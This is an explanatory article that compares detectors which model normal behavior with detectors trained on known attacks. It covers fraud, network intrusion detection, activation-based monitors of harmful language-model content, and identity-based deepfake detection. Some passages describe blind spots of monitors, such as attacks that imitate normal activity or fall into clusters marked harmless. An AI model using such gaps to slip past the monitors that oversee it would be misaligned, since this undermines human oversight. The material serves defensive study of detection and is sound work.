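# Modeling normal behavior versus cataloguing attacks as strategies for detecting AI misbehavior

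## Two ways to build a detector

Misbehavior detection is the automatic search for attacks, fraud and failures in a system's activity, such as network traffic, a video call or a language model's output. A detector scores each case and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Its builders can collect examples of normal behavior and score each new case by how far it departs from them, or they can collect known attacks alongside normal cases and score by resemblance to the attacks. Security engineers, deepfake researchers and AI safety researchers have all faced this choice, which matters most when a new attack differs from the known ones.

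A bank can build a detector for card fraud in two ways. It can train a classifier to distinguish its records of confirmed fraud from a sample of honest purchases, which produces an *attack-trained detector*. Or it can fit a model to a customer's own purchases over the past year and flag new purchases that don't fit, which produces a *one-class detector* and requires no records of fraud. The purchases that a one-class detector learns from are its *trusted set*. If a thief's purchases have slipped into that set unnoticed, the model will treat them as normal.

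Suppose a thief invents a scheme that appears nowhere in the bank's records, a *novel failure*. The attack-trained detector will catch it only if it resembles older fraud. The one-class detector may well catch it, because this customer has never bought anything like it. But customers also do harmless new things, and a one-class detector cannot separate such a *benign novelty* from an attack that is equally unusual. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a traveler who checks e-mail from a hotel computer abroad and gets a warning that someone is trying to log in. In another of the review's examples, a dog is an anomaly to a model of cats and a new breed of cat is a novelty, but the same methods detect both.

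### The best test, and what each strategy puts in its place

Write p₀(x) for the probability density of normal cases, meaning how thickly they lie around the point x, and p₁(x) for the density of attacks. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of normal cases that the detector flags, and the *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of attacks that it flags. Suppose that the operator tolerates an FPR of 5%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, identifies the test with the highest TPR at that price. It flags x when the likelihood ratio

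p₁(x) / p₀(x)

exceeds a cutoff, with the cutoff placed so that 5% of normal cases exceed it. The reasoning is that of shopping on a budget. Flagging a small region around x costs p₀(x) in false alarms and buys p₁(x) in caught attacks. The best use of a fixed budget is to buy the regions with the most attacks per false alarm first, and to stop when the budget runs out.

An attack-trained detector estimates the ratio p₁(x) / p₀(x). If its builders train a classifier on equal numbers of normal cases and attacks, the ideal output is the probability p₁(x) / (p₀(x) + p₁(x)). This probability rises with the ratio, so a cutoff on one is equivalent to a cutoff on the other. The weakness is that p₁ here is the density of the attacks in the training data. When attackers change their methods, the true p₁ changes, and the lemma no longer applies to the old ratio.

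A one-class detector has no examples from which to estimate p₁, so it usually flags x when p₀(x) is low. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, observe that this is the same as putting a cutoff on 1/p₀(x), the likelihood ratio with p₁ held constant. The method is therefore optimal if attacks are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs, but it can do arbitrarily badly if they are far from evenly spread and overlap heavily with normal cases.

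Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) connect the two strategies formally in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They draw artificial "attacks" from a reference distribution and train an ordinary classifier to separate these from the normal data. They prove that the ideal classifier marks out the region where normal data are dense relative to the reference, which is what a density-based one-class detector looks for. The choice of reference is therefore part of the definition of an anomaly, and Steinwart and colleagues note that many popular algorithms implicitly take it to be uniform. So a one-class detector also relies on an assumption about attacks, though a vague one.

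The assumption also depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose the normal gaps between requests to a server follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second. The density e^(−x) is highest at zero, so a density detector with an FPR of 5% flags only gaps longer than 3.0 seconds. If the same gaps are recorded as logarithms, the density becomes x·e^(−x), which approaches zero for very short gaps, and the detector flags gaps below 0.042 seconds and above 4.8 seconds. It now flags a script that sends a request every hundredth of a second, which it missed before, but no longer flags a four-second gap.

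Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how general this is. An invertible change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches volume there, so the ranking of points by density can change even though no information is lost. Under weak conditions, some invertible map turns the normal data into a uniform distribution on a cube, where every point has density 1 and a density detector cannot rank the points. More data or a better density model would not help, since the result holds even for a perfect model. The likelihood ratio is unaffected because the stretching factor divides both p₀ and p₁ and cancels.

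In practice, the builders of a one-class detector express their beliefs about attacks through the features they choose. Good features place attacks where normal data are sparse, and finding them requires some idea of what an attack would change.

### Mahalanobis distance and the one-class support vector machine

The simplest one-class detector in wide use takes the mean μ of the trusted set and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new case x is the square root of

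D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

When features are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance measures each feature's departure from the mean in standard deviations, so a departure of 5 units adds little in a feature that normally varies by 10 and a great deal in one that normally varies by 1. The distance also accounts for correlations. If two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the point (2, 2) lies at a distance of about 2.1, while (2, −2) lies at 8.9 because the features rarely move far in opposite directions. As Ruff and colleagues explain, the method is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian to the normal data and scoring each case by its log-likelihood. Its boundary is therefore always an ellipse or the higher-dimensional equivalent. If normal behavior falls into two separate clusters, the mean lies in the empty space between them, and a strange case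 at the mean gets the lowest possible distance.

The *one-class support vector machine* can draw more flexible boundaries. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) aims to find a simple region such that a new normal case falls outside it with at most a chosen probability. The method uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. The usual Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), is 1 for identical cases and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The kernel implicitly places every case in a space with many more dimensions, where the algorithm looks for the flat surface that separates the trusted set from the origin by the widest margin. A parameter ν between 0 and 1 caps the share of training cases that can fall on the wrong side, so it roughly sets the FPR.

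To score a new case, the detector adds up the case's weighted similarities to certain training examples, called support vectors, and raises an alarm if the total is too low. *Support Vector Novelty Detection* (Weinstein, 2009) reproduces the inventors' observation that, with a Gaussian kernel, the result is a density estimate with a cutoff, built from a subset of the training examples. Ordinary density estimation needs a great deal of data to estimate p₀ everywhere, while this detector needs only one contour of it. The method still assumes that attacks are evenly spread, and it still depends on features, now through the kernel.

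### Measuring a detector

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold. *Calibration* means using data to pick a threshold that meets a target FPR. For a target of 5%, the threshold is set so that the detector flags one in twenty normal cases kept out of training. This requires no examples of attacks, so it works for both strategies. The FPR stays on target only while normal behavior doesn't change, and when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even at a low FPR.

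The *AUROC* compares detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random normal case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value below 0.5 means that attacks tend to look more normal than the normal cases do. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would accept, so it can make a detector look better than it would be in use. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports results for detectors that use a language model's *activations*, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input. One was Mahalanobis distance, and another was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations with labeled unsafe examples. In picking out harmful content on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of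 0.913 and the probe had 0.972. Although these values look close, the probe caught more than twice as many unsafe cases at an FPR of 5% (90%, compared with 41% for Mahalanobis distance).

That comparison also favors the probe because its training data included unsafe examples of the kind it then had to find. The usual practice of splitting a dataset at random into training and test cases has the same effect, since every type of attack appears in both sets and the test measures how well the detector recognizes types it has already seen. A *held-out-attack test* trains the detector on all attack types but one, measures the TPR on the type left out, and repeats this for each type. It is the fairest check of an attack-trained detector against novel failures, though its difficulty depends on how closely the held-out type resembles the others. For a one-class detector, every attack is held out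 in principle, but its builders may have chosen features or settings by watching which ones caught the test attacks, in which case its design partly depends on knowledge of attacks.

### A worked example

A small model shows that detection can depend heavily on an attack's direction from normal data. Let normal data follow a two-dimensional Gaussian centered at (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The known attack has the same shape but is centered at (3, 0). Two novel attacks, absent from the training data, are centered at (0, 3) and (−3, 0). The false positive rate (FPR) is 5% throughout.

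For the known attack, the likelihood ratio is exp(3x₁ − 4.5), which depends only on the first coordinate. The best test is therefore a linear classifier that flags x whenever x₁ exceeds 1.645, a cutoff that 5% of normal cases exceed. The known attack has a mean of 3 in that coordinate, and the classifier catches it 91% of the time. The attack at (0, 3) has the same distribution as normal data in the first coordinate, so the classifier catches only 5% of it, the same as the false alarm rate. The attack at (−3, 0) is centered farther below the cutoff than normal data, and the classifier catches about two cases in a million. A more flexible classifier would not do better, because the linear rule is already optimal for this training data.

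The one-class detector flags points by their distance from the center, which here is the Mahalanobis distance. A share exp(−R²/2) of normal cases lies beyond radius R, so an FPR of 5% puts the threshold at R = 2.45. Each of the three attacks is centered 3 units out, and the detector catches 77% of each. It also flags 77% of any benign novelty at that distance, such as a harmless new activity centered at (0, −3). The linear classifier flags only 5% of that activity. It flags benign novelty at a high rate only when the novelty lies in the direction of the known attack.

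The distance detector does much worse with more dimensions. If the centers stay the same but the data gain 98 coordinates in which attacks and normal cases do not differ, the classifier ignores the extra coordinates and performs as before. The distance detector has to include them in its sum, so the squared distance of a normal case now averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the 5% threshold rises to 124. Attacks average only 109, about one standard deviation below the threshold, so the detector catches about 16% of them.

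| Share flagged at an FPR of 5% | Classifier, 2 or 100 dimensions | Distance, 2 dimensions | Distance, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack, (3, 0) | 91% | 77% | 16% |
| Novel attack, (0, 3) | 5% | 77% | 16% |
| Novel attack, (−3, 0) | 0.0002% | 77% | 16% |
| Benign novelty, (0, −3) | 5% | 77% | 16% |

If an attack is equally likely to come from any direction, the likelihood ratio depends only on distance from the center, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test with the same FPR can catch more than 16% on average. Not knowing the direction lowers the detection rate from 91% to 77% in two dimensions and to 16% in a hundred. Cataloguing still does worse against a truly novel attack, since in 100 dimensions the linear classifier catches about 6% of attacks from a random direction.

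Detection is usually easier than this on real data. Features tend to be correlated, so normal cases vary in far fewer directions than there are features, and an attack that departs from those directions can stand out sharply. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance still reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.91 on the five larger of six language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions.

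### Between the two

Most builders have some examples of failure, and a model of normality can use even a handful. One way is to fit the boundary around the trusted set as before, but add a penalty for each labeled failure inside it. According to Ruff and colleagues, even a few labeled anomalies can improve detection significantly. The labels give the detector some information about which directions matter. Because the boundary still encloses normal data, other kinds of failure can still fall outside it.

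When real failures are lacking, builders may be able to train a detector on substitutes. A technique called Outlier Exposure uses a large set of unrelated data, such as photographs from the web, as stand-ins for anomalies. Theory suggests that estimating the normal region directly should work better than the indirect route of classifying against artificial noise. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that this did not seem to hold for deep networks on images when the stand-ins were natural images.

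Unlabeled data from deployment can also help. Scott and Blanchard train a classifier to separate the trusted set from an unlabeled mixture in which an unknown share π of the cases are attacks. The density of the mixture divided by p₀ equals (1 − π) + π·p₁/p₀, which rises with the true likelihood ratio, so the best test for the mixture is also the best test for the attacks in it, and no attack has to be labeled. However, the method needs the mixture to contain attacks, and its error bound grows as 1/π, so the guarantee is weaker when attacks are rare. The classifier also adapts to the attacks in the sample, and later attacks may differ.

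Chen and colleagues tried a correction that needs very few labels. Their detector sorts safe activations into clusters and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster center. Before correction, it handled benign novelty poorly. When the normal cases included two unfamiliar but harmless kinds of text, its AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models, so on some of them harmful inputs looked more normal than the harmless ones. But the harmful inputs and the unfamiliar harmless ones tended to fall into different clusters. Using labels for 1% of each, they rescaled the scores cluster by cluster, and the AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, about the same as the supervised probe's. The labels came from the same datasets as the test cases, so the result applies to known failures and known kinds of benign novelty. A new attack that fell into a cluster the labels had marked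 as harmless would score lower after the correction.

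## Intrusion detection in computer networks

Intrusion detection is the automatic search for break-ins and misuse in computer logs and network traffic. Security researchers have debated since the 1980s whether to model normal behavior or to catalogue attacks. They call modeling normal behavior with a one-class detector *anomaly detection*, and matching activity against descriptions of known attacks *signature detection*.

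### User profiles and attack signatures

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed detecting intruders by learning how each user normally behaves. She hypothesized that anyone who exploits a weakness in a system has to use the system abnormally. An outsider who guesses passwords produces many failed logins, and a thief with a stolen account may log in at odd hours or run programs the owner never runs. A monitor that looks for abnormal use doesn't need a list of the system's weaknesses, so it might catch attacks on weaknesses that nobody has discovered yet.

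The trusted set is the audit trail, a log of who did what to which file or program, when, and using what resources. Denning's model turns these records into profiles, each describing one measure of behavior, such as a user's failed logins per hour or processor time per session. The simplest statistical version flags any value more than d standard deviations from the mean. If a user's sessions take 20 seconds of processor time on average, with a standard deviation of 5, then setting d = 4 flags every session above 40 seconds. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/d² of observations lie that far out, whatever the distribution, so at d = 4 the false positive rate is at most 6.25% as long as the user's habits don't change.

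Profiles can adapt as habits change, but they may then also adapt to an intruder and treat malicious activity as normal. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still lists this among the weaknesses of anomaly detectors. Denning left open whether her approach could tell intrusions from the many other causes of unusual behavior.

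A signature describes a known attack. It might be a string of bytes that occurs in a particular worm, or a rule that raises an alarm after ten failed logins within a minute. Experts usually write signatures by hand, while an attack-trained detector learns its catalogue from labeled examples. When a signature matches, the alarm identifies the attack, so an analyst knows what to check. However, signatures need constant updating, and an attack that matches none of them goes undetected. A designer can loosen a signature to cover variants of the attack, but it will then match more harmless activity too.

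Few people in the field thought that one method should replace the other. Researchers suggested combining them as early as 1988. IDES, which the research institute SRI International developed following Denning's approach, used both.

### Short sequences of system calls

Programs behave much more predictably than users, so Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) modeled the normal behavior of individual programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They chose programs that run with full administrative privileges, because these can do the most damage and have a limited range of behavior.

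Whenever a program needs something from the operating system, such as access to a file, it makes a *system call*. A complex program may never produce exactly the same complete list of calls twice, but Forrest and colleagues found that the order of calls over short stretches is remarkably consistent. Their method records which calls follow which, and at what distance. Suppose that a normal run consists of these eight calls:

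open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

With a lookahead of three places, the run produces this database:

| Call | Next call | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | – |

Now suppose that a new run is identical except that its fourth call is open instead of mmap. The detector checks every pair of calls up to three places apart and finds four that the database lacks:

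- open, with another open three places later
- read, with open two places later
- open, with another open immediately after it
- open, with getrlimit two places later

In the normal run, getrlimit follows open only directly, so the same two calls at another distance count as a mismatch. Eight calls contain 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 pairs that are one, two or three calls apart, and 4 of these are mismatches, a rate of 22%.

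The main experiment used sendmail, a program that delivers mail on Unix machines. Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 messages that exercised as many of its normal variations as they could think of. These generated more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls, about 1,500 database entries covered them all. Other programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against sendmail's database. Attacks on sendmail had lower mismatch rates: 4.1% for one that abused a command-line option, between 1.5% and 4.2% for four runs of one that overflowed a memory buffer, and only 0.3% for one that exploited an obsolete mail alias.

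In the same experiment, a fault that was not an intrusion scored higher than some attacks. When two mail accounts forwarded to each other, messages went round in a loop and the mismatch rate reached 1.8%, above the rates for the alias attack and the weakest run of the overflow attack. No threshold on the mismatch rate would therefore flag every attack and spare the loop. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold and had not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use, so their results show that attacks disturb the sequence of calls, but not how many false alarms the method would produce. They also expected the method to miss any attack that leaves the sequence normal, such as one that grabs a file in the moment before a program restricts access to it.

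Later work pursued both strategies. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, added normal behavior they had recorded from live use. *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997) instead describes detectors trained on both normal and attacked runs of sendmail, which identified all the abnormal runs in a set of test traces.

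### Axelsson's base-rate argument

How few false alarms does a detector need to be worth running? Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out in 2000 for an imaginary site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer, who has other duties as well. The site logs a million audit records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to intrusions. If b is that share, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

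P(intrusion | alarm) = b·TPR / (b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR)

A detector with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would flag all 20 intrusive records and about 10 of the 999,980 normal ones, so two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only 2% of its alarms would be real.

| FPR | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real, TPR 100% | Share of alarms that are real, TPR 70% |
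|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

The result depends mainly on the FPR. Missing 30% of attacks lowers the figure in the top row only from 67% to 58%, while a tenfold rise in the FPR lowers it to 17%. More generally, real alarms outnumber false ones only if the FPR is below about b times the TPR, so rarer attacks require a proportionally lower FPR. Axelsson also drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggest that people lose trust in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

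This arithmetic applies to any detector, but it matters most for models of normal behavior. Denning's limit of four standard deviations guarantees an FPR of at most 6.25%, or up to 62,500 false alarms per million observations. If the measure followed a Gaussian exactly, the same limit would produce about 63. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 100,000 for a distribution of any shape would require a limit of 316 standard deviations, which would let almost everything through. The usefulness of such a detector therefore depends on how often normal behavior is extremely unusual, and ordinary data provide the least information about those extremes.

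Axelsson compared the requirement with published tests. All the anomaly detection results he classed as low performers had FPRs at least ten times too high. The best signature detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, came close to the target, but detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply on attacks the systems' designers had not seen. A statistical model of sequences also came close in a test on system calls from nine privileged programs, which suggests that narrow, regular behavior is easier to model.

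Defenders of anomaly detection can point out that the argument assumes the detector judges small pieces of activity one by one. Axelsson concedes that an impostor using a stolen account may affect many more than ten records. At a site with 24 users, a detector that judged each user's activity a whole day at a time would make 24 decisions a day, and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean one false alarm in about six weeks. However, it would detect intrusions later, and the intruder may have finished by the end of the day.

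### Why security teams rarely deployed anomaly detectors

Ten years later, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for network traffic, but companies used hardly any of them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks where machine learning succeeds.

Machine learning is good at finding more of what it has already seen. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector has examples of normal traffic only. Treating everything else as suspect makes sense only if those examples cover all normal traffic. "Outside the Closed World" takes its title from this assumption, which network traffic does not satisfy. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning would probably be better at finding variations of known attacks, when trained on examples of them, than at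 finding new kinds of attack, which is what most researchers recommended it for.

Errors also do far more harm than in most commercial uses. If an online shop recommends the wrong book, the customer ignores it. In intrusion detection, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage, so a detector needs low rates of both.

Even a correct report of an anomaly may be of little use. An operator who learns that a machine's web traffic does not fit its profile still has to find out what happened and whether it matters. Sommer and Paxson call the distance between an unusual event and a report that someone can act on the *semantic gap*. Part of this gap comes from local rules, which a model of traffic statistics does not contain unless someone adds them. For example, one organization may forbid file sharing that another considers routine.

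Network traffic also varies much more than an outsider might expect. Data volume, connection length and the mix of applications can all change greatly within minutes, and harmless surges are common. Averages over hours or days are steadier but can hide a short attack. A related difficulty is that standard research datasets sort attacks into several types but put all harmless traffic into a single class. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (Wilkinson and Thomson, 2025) points this out and uses clustering to look for meaningful subgroups within that class. A class that mixes different kinds of traffic is hard to enclose in a single boundary, for the same reason that Mahalanobis distance fails on two separate clusters.

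Good test data were scarce because real traffic contains private information, so researchers relied heavily on simulated traffic from the DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999, which was already out of date. Axelsson had suspected that the harmless traffic in that evaluation varied too little between training and testing to show how many false alarms a detector would raise in an unfamiliar situation. Intruders can also imitate normal activity.

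Sommer and Paxson still saw a role for machine learning in intrusion detection. They recommended first defining which attacks the detector should find, in what kind of network, and how much harm a missed attack would do. The scope should be narrow enough that the builder can explain why the chosen features would reveal those attacks. Builders should also try to reduce the effect of errors, for instance by grouping related alarms or checking them against other information. For evaluation, Sommer and Paxson wanted real traffic, preferably from several networks, and a close look at individual detections and false alarms to find out what the detector had actually learned. The most convincing test would be whether network operators found it useful. They also suggested using a learned detector to identify which features matter, so that engineers could then write a conventional rule.

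### The case for modeling normal traffic

Defenders of anomaly detection mostly reply that the alternative depends on labels that operators don't have. *GESR* (2026), which presents a detector of stealthy communication, argues that labeled attacks are scarce, late and often incomplete, so a classifier becomes brittle once attackers change their behavior. The detector learns only from benign traffic, represented as a graph of communication between machines. It then ranks machines by how suspicious they are, and is evaluated mainly at very low false positive rates. *GESR* thus accepts much of the 2010 critique, since its detector has a definite target and its ranking lets analysts spend their limited time on the most suspicious machines.

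*IDSForge* (2026) also defends training on benign traffic alone, but concedes that existing detectors trained this way become outdated as traffic changes and raise many false alarms. It attributes part of the problem to their reliance on comparing a single score with a threshold, which does not show analysts where normal behavior ends. It proposes a detector that learns behavioral rules, explains its decisions, and lets operators confirm false positives during use. This addresses the semantic gap, although an analyst who can see which rule a connection broke must still determine whether it was an attack.

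*Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (Rasyidi, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) tests autoencoders as detectors of unseen attacks. Autoencoders are neural networks that compress an input and try to reconstruct it. One trained only on normal traffic tends to reconstruct unfamiliar traffic badly, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. Some of the networks tested included a simulated quantum circuit as a layer, and well-configured versions of these detected unseen attack types more reliably than both classical autoencoders and classifiers trained on attacks. But performance varied greatly with the design, and an operator with no examples of future attacks can't be sure which configuration will work well.

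Scarce labels make it harder to catalogue attacks, but this is not evidence that a model of normal traffic catches new attacks at an acceptable false positive rate. Establishing that requires testing both kinds of detector on attacks that were held out when the detectors were built.

### Tests on attacks left out of training

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran such a test with every detector calibrated to a false positive rate of 1%. The test used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard dataset of harmless traffic and staged attacks captured over five days. Each case is a *flow*, which summarizes one exchange between two machines in 82 numbers, such as its duration and packet sizes.

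Four of the detectors were trained on attacks. Two of them, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and the other two were neural networks, one convolutional and one a transformer. All four caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families in their training data. Zaro then retrained them, leaving out a different one of the six families each time. For comparison, he fitted two one-class detectors, an autoencoder and an isolation forest, to benign flows. An isolation forest splits the data at random and scores a flow by how few splits it takes to separate it from the rest.

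| Share of unseen attacks caught at an FPR of 1% | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
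| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

The attack-trained detectors performed much worse on unseen attack families but still beat the one-class detectors on average. Their best result was on distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target from many machines at once, probably because these resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks that remained in the training data. The choice of model also mattered. Random forest caught almost twice as many unseen attacks as XGBoost after training on the same kind of data.

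The results behind these averages varied widely between runs. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of five runs and about 25% in the other three, although the runs differed only in random choices such as which flows went into training. The transformer caught 88% of unseen botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. The botnet and web test sets were also small, with 221 and 32 flows per run respectively.

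The one-class detectors look much better by AUROC, averaging 0.88 for the isolation forest and 0.90 for the autoencoder. Most attacks scored higher than a typical benign flow, but few scored higher than the most unusual 1% of benign flows. An FPR of 1% is also a thousand times Axelsson's target.

Xu and Liu (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, came to the opposite conclusion on the original version of the same dataset. They withheld three attack types from training: two slow forms of denial of service and a botnet. A one-class support vector machine caught 65% of these attacks, while a simple neural network trained on other attacks caught 17.5%. However, the detectors had very different false positive rates. Of the 13,261 benign flows in the test, the one-class detector flagged about 882 (6.7%) and the neural network 33 (0.25%). The one-class detector caught almost four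 times as many attacks but raised 27 times as many false alarms. The neural network would have caught more attacks at a lower threshold, and it is unclear from these figures which detector would catch more at the same false positive rate.

The two experiments show how much a one-class detector depends on the implicit assumptions about attacks built into it. Xu and Liu's support vector machine caught between 57% and 95% of denial-of-service attacks, depending on the type, and less than 1% of port scans. Zaro's isolation forest caught 61% of port scans and almost no denial-of-service attacks. The experiments used different thresholds and data preparation, but both detectors were trained on the benign part of essentially the same traffic.

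All these tests stay within one network. Moving a detector to another network changes both the normal traffic and the attacks. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests attack-trained classifiers on two datasets. A random forest was 95.08% accurate on one and 99.79% on the other when training and test data came from the same source, but its performance dropped sharply when the sources differed. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews earlier studies with similar results, including one in which four nearly perfect classifiers did no better than chance on other datasets. Another study in the review found a substantial average drop in performance for one-class detectors too. These detectors can be refitted to a new network without labeled attacks, but this requires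 traffic that is free of intrusions.

Calibration can worsen even when a detector stays on the same network. When Zaro trained on the earlier part of each traffic category and tested on the later part, the false positive rates of three detectors trained on attacks rose from the 1% target to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

### What security teams run now

Rasyidi and colleagues write that conventional network detectors still rely heavily on rules and signatures. Snort and Suricata, two widely used tools, match traffic against lists of rules. Anomaly detection usually serves as an additional source of alarms.

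*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) describes two platforms used by security operations centers, the teams that monitor an organization's systems. Wazuh collects logs from individual machines and checks them mainly against predefined rules, so it misses activity that stays below the limits in those rules. OpenSearch has an anomaly detector for measurements over time, such as the number of failed logins in each interval. Its algorithm, Random Cut Forest, learns the usual pattern and gives a high grade to values that depart from it. The detector can flag a surge that no rule covers, but it cannot determine whether the surge is malicious, and a slow attack may never cause one.

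Henshaw and Karmakar tested Wazuh and OpenSearch on 75 login scenarios they had staged and labeled themselves. Wazuh missed 68.6% of the anomalous scenarios and OpenSearch missed 74.5%. They also gave written descriptions of the scenarios to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, with instructions that listed seven behavioral cues and a severity scale. The model missed 11.8%. The difference was largest for 20 borderline cases, where the language model caught 80%, Wazuh 20%, and OpenSearch 15%.

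The language model had not learned from this site's normal logins or from a labeled set of its attacks, but its instructions listed cues to look for. It has a large advantage in detection, but the test provides very little evidence about false alarms, because the reported percentages imply that only 24 of the 75 scenarios were normal. The language model flagged two of those, Wazuh one and OpenSearch none. With so few normal cases, one false alarm amounts to an FPR of 4%, and no result could show whether a detector meets a target anywhere near Axelsson's 1 in 100,000.

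## Deepfake detectors built for one person

A *deepfake* is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI, usually so that a person appears to say or do something they never did. Deepfake videos use three main techniques. A *face swap* puts the target's face on another person but keeps that person's expressions and head movements. A *lip-sync* fake changes only the mouth in genuine video of the target, to match a new soundtrack. A *reenactment*, or puppet-style fake, animates the target's face with a performer's movements.

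*Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (Norman and Farid, 2025) divides detection methods into three families. Data-based methods train a classifier on real and fake videos, which makes them attack-trained detectors. Artifact-based methods look for particular flaws that generators leave. Identity-based methods are based on the assumption that people have distinctive expressions and movements when they speak, and check whether the person in a video moves like the person they appear to be.

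A head of state is a promising subject for an identity-based detector because hours of authentic footage are easy to find, and one person talking to a camera varies far less than traffic on a computer network.

### Correlations between facial movements

Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, built one-class detectors for Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. They hypothesized that each person's facial and head movements go together in a distinct, though probably not unique, way. Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, give the example of Obama, who tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. The method has three steps:

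1. Software called OpenFace2 tracks the face in every frame. It measures the strength of *action units*, a standard code for facial muscle movements such as raising the inner eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the mouth. The detector uses 16 of these, together with the head's nod, its sideways tilt, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips.
2. For each 10-second clip, the detector computes the correlation between every pair of these 20 measurements, which gives (20 × 19)/2 = 190 numbers. A correlation near 1 means that two movements rise and fall together, and one near −1 means that one rises as the other falls.
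3. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the authentic clips of one politician. A new clip outside the boundary counts as fake.

Correlations ignore how large each movement is, so an impersonator who smiles and nods as much as Obama will still look wrong if the smiles and nods don't coincide the way Obama's do.

Agarwal and colleagues collected 12.5 hours of Obama speaking, mostly straight to the camera, and cut the footage into 207,590 overlapping clips. For the other politicians they had between 2.2 and 6.1 hours. They trained on 80% of the clips, and no stretch of video was used for both training and testing. The test cases included 1,004 random people and each politician's comic impersonators. The team also made face swaps from the impersonators' videos, as well as lip-sync and puppet-style fakes of Obama.

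*Detecting Synthetic Faces by Understanding Real Faces* (Agarwal, 2021) gives the full results. Agarwal treats authentic clips as positives, so the last column below shows her figures converted to false alarms.

| Obama detector tested against | AUROC, 10-second clips | AUROC, longer segments | Authentic clips flagged at a TPR of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random people | 0.95 | 0.98 | 21% |
| Comic impersonators | 0.94 | 0.99 | 25% |
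| Face swaps | 0.95 | 0.99 | 19% |
| Lip-sync fakes | 0.83 | 0.93 | 51% |
| Puppet-style fakes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 15% |

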